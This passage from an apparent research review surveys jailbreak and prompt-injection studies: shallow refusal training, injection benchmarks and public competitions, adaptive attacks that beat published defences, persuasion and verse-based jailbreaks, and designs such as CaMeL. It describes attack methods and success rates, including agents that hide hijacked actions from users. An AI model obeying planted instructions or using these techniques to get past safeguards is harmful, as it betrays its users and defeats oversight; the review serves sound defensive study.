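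Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to make disagreeable statements and fed its sentences to the original. From the fitted curve, they predicted that the original's behaviour would change after about three sentences, and it did. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. When they repeated the procedure on the base model, *β* was a fifth as large. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. The experiment supports the calculation for tone and opinions, but it did not test whether a few sentences would also make the model give detailed instructions for something dangerous.

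The theory applies most naturally to personas. Sentences consistently written in the voice of an unscrupulous character are much more likely to come from an author who writes such characters than from a careful assistant, so each one shifts the odds towards that author. The theory therefore suggests that a detailed persona should work better than a bare label, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) did find a feature inside one model that responds most strongly to persona jailbreaks. But responsible novelists also describe villains, so a prompt that describes a villain, rather than being written in a villain's voice, may favour a component that plays the part convincingly but still leaves out the dangerous details.

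Also, not every sentence counts in full. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applies the same log-odds reasoning to prompts containing examples and gives less weight to examples that largely repeat one another.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Both the suffix search of Zou and colleagues and the enthusiastic-opening attack target the start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence of why that works. The researchers compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models by measuring the KL divergence between their predictions at each token of the same 330 harmful answers. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, which means safety training had changed how an answer begins far more than how it continues.

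One can write the probability of a harmful answer as a product:

*p*(answer) = *p*(first token) × *p*(rest of the answer | first token)

Training can bring the product of a harmful answer's token probabilities close to zero just by making the first token unlikely, while the probability of the rest stays near 1. This shortcut works as long as nobody interferes with the opening. When Qi and colleagues forced the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, to begin with a stock refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

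Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model generates, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, training no longer penalizes the harmful text it would produce after a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that common training methods concentrate their changes on early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to a training signal that weakens at later positions.

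Qi and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness by training Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests, partly with answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Before this training, the model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given 40 tokens. Afterwards, these rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. (Writing part of the model's reply goes beyond a black-box jailbreak as defined earlier, but it isolates the effect.) The success rate of the suffix search on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, and the model remained almost as useful on ordinary instructions.

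This is better evidence than the earlier comparison of predictions, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the vulnerability changed with it, but it is not conclusive. Half of the time the added safety training used ordinary refusals, so greater depth may not explain the whole improvement. The remaining 19% also suggests that the suffixes do more than get past the opening. The tests included no persona prompts or fictional framings. A model that takes a request to be harmless fiction may never come close to refusing, so deeper refusal training could matter less against such prompts.

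Shallow safety training would help explain an earlier result, in which Llama 2 eventually answered many plain requests when researchers sampled 100 responses to each. Random sampling occasionally picks an opening other than a refusal, and such training does little to make the model refuse after that.

Later work treats shallowness as a product of particular training methods, which developers can change. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, with much of the gain well past the opening of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and trains models to assess the request before committing to an answer, which spreads the changes from training across that assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), however, found that models'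 internal states separate harmful from harmless text increasingly clearly as a response goes on, provided that researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model may therefore continue an answer that its internal states represent as harmful.

### Jailbreaking as alignment in reverse

Alignment usually means training a model to behave as its developers want. *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) called jailbreaking "inference-time misalignment", inference being the stage at which a trained model answers prompts. The group's EACL 2026 version, *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, develops the comparison, arguing that an attacker reverses the developer's objective. The attacker wants a source of prompts that scores well on harm, rather than a model that scores well on safety, with a penalty for prompts that stray too far from natural text.

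A simple way to approach this goal is to generate *N* variants of a prompt and keep the one that scores best. Beetham and colleagues prove that the shortfall from an ideal source of prompts is at most

KL / (*N* − 1)

where KL is the divergence between the ideal source and the one that the attacker actually uses. If that divergence is 10, the limit is 1 after 11 variants and 0.1 after 101. The result gives a theoretical reason for the effect of larger response budgets. It does not show that attacks succeed, because the ideal source of prompts might itself fail against a well-defended model. In their tests on six models, the average success rate rose from 32.7% with one try to 79.5% with 100, but they counted successes by keyword matching, which can greatly overstate them.

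They also propose a measure of vulnerability, the *Safety-Net*. Let *R*ᵤ be a reward for harmful output. The Safety-Net is

(average *R*ᵤ of a fully unsafe model) − (average *R*ᵤ of the safe model after someone has optimised it for harm)

where the optimisation penalises distance from the safe model, as before. A small gap means that safety training left little standing in the way. The gap is hard to measure, so Beetham and colleagues prove that it can be no larger than the spread (highest minus lowest value) of *R*ᵤ − *R*ₛ over possible outputs, where *R*ₛ is the safety reward, and they estimate the spread instead. For each request they generate ten variants, record how readily the model would open with agreement, and subtract the lowest value from the highest.

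Models with higher scores tended to resist attacks better. Llama 2-7B scored high and was hard to jailbreak, while Falcon-7B scored low and was easy. Pythia-7B was an exception, scoring fairly high although it was among the easier models to jailbreak. The theory offers limited support for using the score to judge resistance. An upper limit on a safety margin shows only how large the margin could be, so a model with a high limit may still have hardly any. The estimate also measures how far wording can shift a model's readiness to agree, and a large shift might just as well be a bad sign. Beetham and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and the score would need to predict results on models outside the original comparison before a developer could rely on it.

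### How far the proofs reach

The mixture theorem depends on separable components, but two other arguments reach similar conclusions without them. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide a prompt into a concept, such as cake baking, and a query, meaning the words around it. They assume that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely without eliminating them, and that an attacker can shift the model's output distribution by a certain amount by changing the query. From these assumptions they derive a lower bound on the chance that a jailbreak exists. Their theorem is titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but it assumes an answer to the key question of how far real wording can shift a model's output.

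Like Wei and colleagues, Su and colleagues trace jailbreaks to the penalty for distance from the original model. They changed the penalty so that, for harmful requests, it kept the model close to the original model's response to a safer version of the prompt. The average success rate across the attacks in the HarmBench test fell from 42.0% to 37.0%, which is a small improvement if the penalty is a main cause.

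Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, examine how a model's internal structure can leave it open to jailbreaks. Ideally, whether a model refuses would depend only on its estimate of how harmful the request is. They look for small changes to the input that leave this estimate intact but move the model from refusing towards answering. Several standard parts of the network generally create directions for such changes, and the remaining parts can cancel these directions only if they also preserve the model's ability to answer harmless requests. This creates a conditional trade-off between safety and usefulness. The analysis covers continuous changes to the numbers that represent the input, whereas an attacker with a chat window can only swap one token for another, so some of the directions may not correspond to any sentence that someone could type.

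Wolf and colleagues suggest that a cap on prompt length could in principle prevent these attacks, but if three sentences are enough for an attack, the cap would have to be so short that it ruled out most ordinary uses. The greater obstacle for an attacker is finding a prompt that works. Their proof constructs one by sampling from the bad component, which an outsider cannot do, and their experiment used a fine-tuned copy of a model with public weights. Against a commercial model, an attacker has to search by trial and error.

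All of these proofs about wording assume a model without classifier safeguards. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some specially constructed models, no filter much faster than the model can reliably detect harmful prompts. They concede that these models may behave in contrived ways. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that such filters work for every model, but does not establish how well a given filter works on a given product.

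For the same reason, none of the theorems gives a success rate. Applying Wolf and colleagues' formula to a commercial assistant would require its *α* and *β*, which outsiders cannot measure directly. Even with those values, the formula would cover only the behaviour of the next sentence, not a whole answer.

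## Experiments on prompt injection

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The model outputs a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that the surrounding software treats as a command to fetch the messages. The software fetches them and adds their text to the same sequence of tokens as the system prompt and the user's request. If one message contains an instruction to forward the company's invoices to an outside address, the model may output a second tool call that forwards them.

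The software marks where each part of the input begins, but these marks are also tokens, and the model learns how to treat them only through training. An attacker can therefore write text that resembles trusted text.

A prompt injection is *direct* when the user tries to override the system prompt, and *indirect* when a third party plants instructions in a web page, file or email. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction. Greshake and colleagues' paper, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, is usually cited for indirect injection.

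### AgentDojo, a controlled test

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test bed from simulated applications for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Each application has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The researchers planted the injections where a stranger could plausibly write, and paired every user task with every injection task in the same application:

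(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases

Ordinary code scores each case by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards, for instance to check whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack, the share of cases in which it completes the task correctly despite an attack, and the share in which the attacker achieves their goal.

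The models of mid-2024 completed fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% once the researchers added a separate attack detector. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because a weak model that falls for an injection often fails at the attacker's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives agents the attackers' goals as ordinary user requests, to check whether they can carry them out at all.

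Attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing someone an authentication code. But in their main attack, Debenedetti and colleagues used the same generic message against every model, so the low success rates are for an attacker who makes one standard attempt and doesn't learn from the result.

### Two public competitions

Competitions with prize money test agents against people who learn from the results of their attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Over a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these got an agent to break the rules of its deployment.

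About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, yet the paper gives an average success rate of 12.7%. It divides successes by user sessions, and one session can presumably contain many attempts. The paper also breaks the rate down by type of violation and injection.

| What the attacker obtained | Indirect | Direct | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Confidential information | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
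| Prohibited content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Pursuit of a forbidden objective | No figure | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Any violation | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

Indirect injection produced prohibited content about three times as often as direct injection, and prohibited actions almost nine times as often. Participants chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, the large gap for actions fits Willison's warning that a model with a good record of refusing harmful questions may still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

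The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attack per scenario caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario caused them in nearly all scenarios for most models. All the attacks had already worked at least once, so the figures apply to an attacker with a good collection of known attacks rather than a beginner.

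Dziemian and colleagues report on a later Gray Swan competition that allowed only indirect injection and also set a higher bar for success. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply to the user. In one, the agent had to mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

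Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace for every model, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

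Requiring concealment lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply passed the judge in only about half of those. Other features of the design favoured the attacker, who could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to target. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

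Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of near-identical attacks from a single template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues infer a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. That seems a fair reading, but participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another.

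### Hijacked actions and harmful text

Nearly all of this evidence is about actions taken by agents. In AgentDojo, attackers try to make the agent send a payment, make a booking or leak a message, and 39 of the 41 scenarios in the later competition include an automatic check of what the agent did. An attack can cause most of these actions, such as approving the job applicant's CV, without overriding any safety training.

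The 2025 competition comes closest to testing jailbreaks in the strict sense, because its "prohibited content" includes malicious code and scams. Indirect injection produced prohibited content in 15.9% of sessions, compared with 36.8% for actions. But the category also includes copyrighted text, so the figure is a poor guide to whether a hidden instruction could get a model to give, for example, directions for making a weapon.

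### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests measure very little, since real attackers adapt to the defence. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the kind of attack most likely to beat it. Their automated attacks generate candidate texts, score the results and use the scores to produce better candidates. The group also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

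| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
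| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model in a similar way, for agents | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

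Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences, and Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark. Many of the attacks on the trained models worked by imitating a system prompt, as one would expect if the models treat text as authoritative based on its appearance.

The MELON defense runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the same tool calls appear both times, they probably came from the documents rather than the user. The automated search had no information about how MELON works, but by chance it found injections that triggered the tool call only in the first run.

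A successful injection may read like an ordinary office notice, so a detector strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of legitimate text. David C also warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defense, since they stop unsophisticated attacks with little overhead.

The results show that these defences can be beaten, but not how hard that would be for a typical attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed ample computing power, and their search against the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service would probably hide. Human attackers had less information but did better. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario.

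Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the researchers tested them on requests for harmful text. The tests of StruQ and Data Sentinel measured whether an attacker could make the model print a specific phrase or do the wrong classification task, so they did not measure harmful text or hijacked actions.

Google's experience follows the same pattern. SecurityBrief UK reports that simple defences for Gemini substantially reduced the success of fixed attacks but worked less well against adaptive ones. Google DeepMind (2025) then trained Gemini on a large set of automatically generated injections and reported that attacks succeeded less often, with little loss of performance on normal tasks. Google's researchers called Gemini 2.5 their most secure family so far, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. A model can improve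 on its predecessor and still lag behind its competitors. The competition also ran in simulated settings, not in Google's products. For those products, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists further defences, such as content classifiers, removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation.

### Rates in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's description of its tests of a new model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 system cards include prompt injection rates, but the rates measure different things.

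| Model | Test | Success rate | Attempts behind the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 78.6% | Up to 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 57.1% | Up to 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | 200 per scenario |
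| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | 200 per scenario |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 5.5% | Up to 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.8% | Up to 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% | Up to 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.05% | Rate per attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% | Rate per attempt |

Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection depended heavily on the setting, according to figures VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card. Every attack failed in a constrained coding environment, but when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, attacks usually succeeded within 200 attempts. Added safeguards reduced that success rate by about a quarter.

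The later coding figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that quotes the card for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored worse than the older Opus 4.6, but it was not necessarily a weaker model, because the attacks reported in the two cards may have differed in strength. Comparisons within one benchmark are safer. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result to date on Gray Swan's benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, that result was 2.6%, and Opus 5 has since improved on it.

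OpenAI's rates come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which reports an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card. The other two versions of GPT-5.6 scored slightly better than Sol on indirect injection, at 3.32% and 2.94%. These are the shares of individual attempts that succeeded, so Sol's 3.77% is not comparable to Opus 5's 2.0% after up to 15 attempts. If every attempt on Sol had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0377)¹⁵, or about 44%. The true figure would be lower if the successes cluster in a few easy scenarios. The two companies also used different attacks and scenarios, so matching the number of attempts would still not show which model is safer.

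VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*, a comparison from mid-2026, found no published injection rate for Google's Gemini 3. In an outside test, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model. Of these, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer's system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text that arrives through tools. Training rewards the model for ignoring a lower-ranked instruction when it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The GPT-5.6 card defines direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and the rate of 0.05% suggests that the model has learned that part of the ranking well. The higher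 rate for indirect injection may mean that the model has learned less well to ignore instructions in tool output, or that the indirect attacks were better. The card's rates cannot show how much the training contributed, since that would require a comparison with the same model trained without it.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Another approach is to limit what can happen if a model follows a planted instruction. Debenedetti and other researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed the best-known design, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together.

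Suppose a user asks an assistant to send meeting minutes to a client whose address is in a shared document. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the document, finds the address and sends the minutes there. A second model reads the document and returns the address, but it cannot call tools or send instructions to the planner. An injection in the document therefore cannot add a step to the program.

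An injected instruction could still change the address. Willison had earlier proposed separating the two models, but separation alone would let the minutes go to the attacker. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call. In the example, the policy could refuse to send a confidential file to an address taken from a document that outsiders can edit.

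*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which restricts the agent's access to the system as a whole. A sandbox that permits email also permits an email containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL allows or blocks each message according to where its contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python for its plans, because some features of the language make it hard to tell in advance where information might flow. *CaMeLoT* is meant to verify plans before they run.

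CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, and it works differently because it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Better wording alone will therefore not defeat it, provided that its policies are right and its software has no bugs. But somebody has to write those policies, and the design suits tasks that the planner can lay out in advance better than open-ended ones, such as a request to do whatever an email asks. It also protects actions much more than text, because an injection can still make the second model return a false summary, which the user may believe.

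### Whether the flaw can be removed

In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". In security, a *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no built-in division between instructions and data. On this view, developers can reduce the likelihood and damage of an attack, but a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

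OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The strongest evidence on the other side is Anthropic's result for Opus 5 as a browser agent, where attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. This is impressive, but 129 scenarios cannot establish immunity. Even if they were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also look for scenarios that the testers left out. Nasr and colleagues point out more generally that passing a test does not prove that a defence is secure.

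David C's argument rules out a guarantee against prompt injection, since a model has no built-in division, but it does not set a minimum success rate for attacks. Models reliably learn many distinctions that nobody built into them. The success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which suggests that there is room for further improvement. How low the rate needs to be depends on an agent's exposure. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, though few of these will be attacks.

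The dispute has limited bearing on design, because David C also recommends safeguards outside the model and cites CaMeL as one of the first major designs of this kind. A simpler rule in the post, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading email from strangers could then use only the tools that strangers may use, so it could not forward the invoices even if it tried to follow the instruction.

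## Experiments on changing the meaning or setting of a request

In most of the injection experiments, code could check whether an agent had taken an action, such as sending money. Semantic steering usually produces text, so someone has to judge how harmful the text is. A study can show that new wording turned a refusal into an answer without showing that the answer would help anyone do harm. This distinction matters more for instructions, which are dangerous only if they work, than for a hateful article, which is harmful in itself.

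### Persuasion

Persuasive prompts keep the request recognisable but add reasons to grant it, such as evidence, an expert's approval or an appeal to sympathy. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite any request using a named technique. They then sent 33,600 rewritten versions of 42 harmful requests to an ordinary copy of GPT-3.5, which refused the plain versions. Logical argument and appeals to authority worked best, succeeding more than 60% of the time in some categories of harm, while threats did fairly poorly. The researchers counted an answer as a success only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the highest of five harm ratings, which is a much stricter test than checking whether the model refused.

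The paper's best-known figures come from another experiment, in which the attack tried all 40 techniques up to ten times on each of 50 requests, stopping at the first success. It succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2 7B and GPT-4, and on 94% of requests to GPT-3.5. However, up to 400 attempts per request would raise the success rate of even a weak method. With up to 120 attempts, the rates were 68% for Llama 2, 86% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4, but zero for the two Claude models of the time. Zeng and colleagues compared these rates with those of other attacks, but not with the rate for the plain request repeated equally often, so the earlier experiment is better evidence that the persuasion itself had an effect.

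In 2025, researchers at Wharton Generative AI Labs, part of the University of Pennsylvania, ran a better-controlled test. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context, and held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. Persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%. Schneier's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* reports a rise from 28.1% to 67.4% when the user asked for an insult, and from 38.5% to 76.5% when the user asked how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Fortune (2025) reports that invoking a famous AI researcher raised compliance with the lidocaine request from 5% to 95%. The matched controls make this strong evidence of steering, but an insult that the user has asked for does little harm, and lidocaine is far from the most dangerous substance a chemist could make.

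A larger follow-up came out in May 2026. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of them set to generate a stretch of reasoning before answering. The researchers asked for help in making six controlled substances and used seven principles of persuasion, with 500 conversations for each combination:

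3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000 conversations

Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the model has already granted an easier request) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (other people do the same) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority (an expert is asking) | 25% | 35% |
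| Scarcity (time is running out) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour) | 24% | 31% |

Commitment had the largest effect, but its persuasive version added an earlier exchange, so it tested gradual escalation as much as persuasion. The average for the other six principles rose from about 34% to 46%.

Meincke and colleagues used a pilot to choose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the control rate of 35.3% does not show how often these models usually help with drug synthesis. Persuasion has the most room to increase compliance on such borderline requests, and it may do much less where a model refuses firmly. The judge graded answers by how specific they were, and a top grade required details such as quantities or temperatures. The grade did not depend on whether the procedure would work, so a top-graded answer could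 still be wrong.

The gain of 16 percentage points is less than half the 39-point gain in the 2025 study. Meincke and colleagues note that the earlier study used a smaller model without reasoning and included an easier request, the insult. But the insult cannot explain much of the difference, because compliance with the drug request alone rose by 38 points in that study. Lidocaine may also have been an easy case, but the newer models seem harder to persuade, as Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* also concludes. Their written reasoning sometimes identified the flattery.

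Meincke and colleagues found a gain in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and conclude that susceptibility to persuasion is a property of language models as a class. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gives reason to doubt this with a technique outside their seven principles: making a large request, having it refused and then making a smaller one. The smaller request was for a negative opinion about a type of institution. After refusing the larger request, Claude Opus 5 complied with the smaller one 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. The same technique lowered compliance from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

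Jordan also tried the method on requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused. None of the six models tested complied significantly more often, and Opus 5 complied less often. The requests mostly asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, rather than an opinion. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests to ask only for an explanation of the topic, the refusal disappeared in 263 cases. This is not a jailbreak, since the person asking no longer gets what they originally wanted. But it suggests that what a request asks for can matter more than how politely or cleverly somebody asks, and that results on mild requests are a poor guide to results on dangerous ones.

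### Verse, stories and scholarly tasks

Fictional and task framing disguises a harmful request as one for a story scene or an interpretation of a difficult text, so the harmful content becomes part of doing the task well. In Wei and colleagues' terms, the unfamiliar style exploits mismatched generalisation, and the assigned task creates competing objectives.

Verse has received the most attention. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request, and sent them to 25 models. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time. They also had a model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark from prose into verse, which raised the attack success rate from 8.1% to 43.1%.

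| Model | Benchmark prose | The same prompts in verse | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 9.7% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% | 62% |

The converted prompts are better evidence because they can be compared with prose versions of the same requests. The hand-written poems covered other topics, and their writers were trying to make them work. There were only 20 of them, so GPT-5's 10% success rate represents two poems. Small models refused more often than larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they could not interpret the request in the poem. The converted prompts succeeded 1.5% of the time on GPT-5 nano and 6.1% on GPT-5.

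Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer was unsafe. Their criteria covered instructions and technical details, but also "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request. An answer could therefore count as unsafe without containing anything usable, so the 62% figure doesn't measure the share of poems that yielded working instructions. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the model judges and human raters on 600 outputs, and describe their rates as a probable lower bound. That description is hard to reconcile with their observation, in the same passage, that model judges tend to overcount harmful answers. The large difference between prose and verse is still good evidence that verse weakens refusals, at least on the more vulnerable models.

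In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) altered poems and prose prompts to find out why verse works as a jailbreak. They used one open model, Qwen3-14B, and 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts for each test. Removing the rhyme scheme turned five of 30 successful poems into failures, and adding rhyme to refused prose produced unsafe answers in seven of 30 cases. Those seven succeeded because making the lines rhyme had meant replacing words that commonly trigger refusals, not because of the rhyme itself. Restoring the harmful vocabulary to poems and removing it from prose changed the outcomes, whereas swapping more neutral words did not.

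The researchers also examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A simple classifier using these weights could distinguish verse from prose almost perfectly, but it was much worse at predicting whether the answer would be unsafe. So the model represents the fact that a prompt is a poem, but refusal still fails. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from the combined effect of irregularities in style and vocabulary, not from any single poetic device. Their tests are small, but the finding about vocabulary supports the fairly mundane explanation that part of refusal training attaches to particular words.

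In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in five unusual styles, including bureaucratic prose, theological debate and stream-of-consciousness memoir, and asked the models to perform a scholarly task on each text. Across 31 models, the plain requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones between 36.8% and 64.7%, depending on the style. Every rewritten prompt had both an unusual style and a scholarly task, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

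The judges in this study had to classify an answer as unsafe when uncertain, and they saw only the model's response, not the original request. They could therefore recognise harmful material but could not check whether it answered the question, which is a serious omission when prompts disguise the question so heavily. The low rate of unsafe verdicts for plain requests is somewhat reassuring, but a plain refusal is much easier to classify than a commentary on an obscure text.

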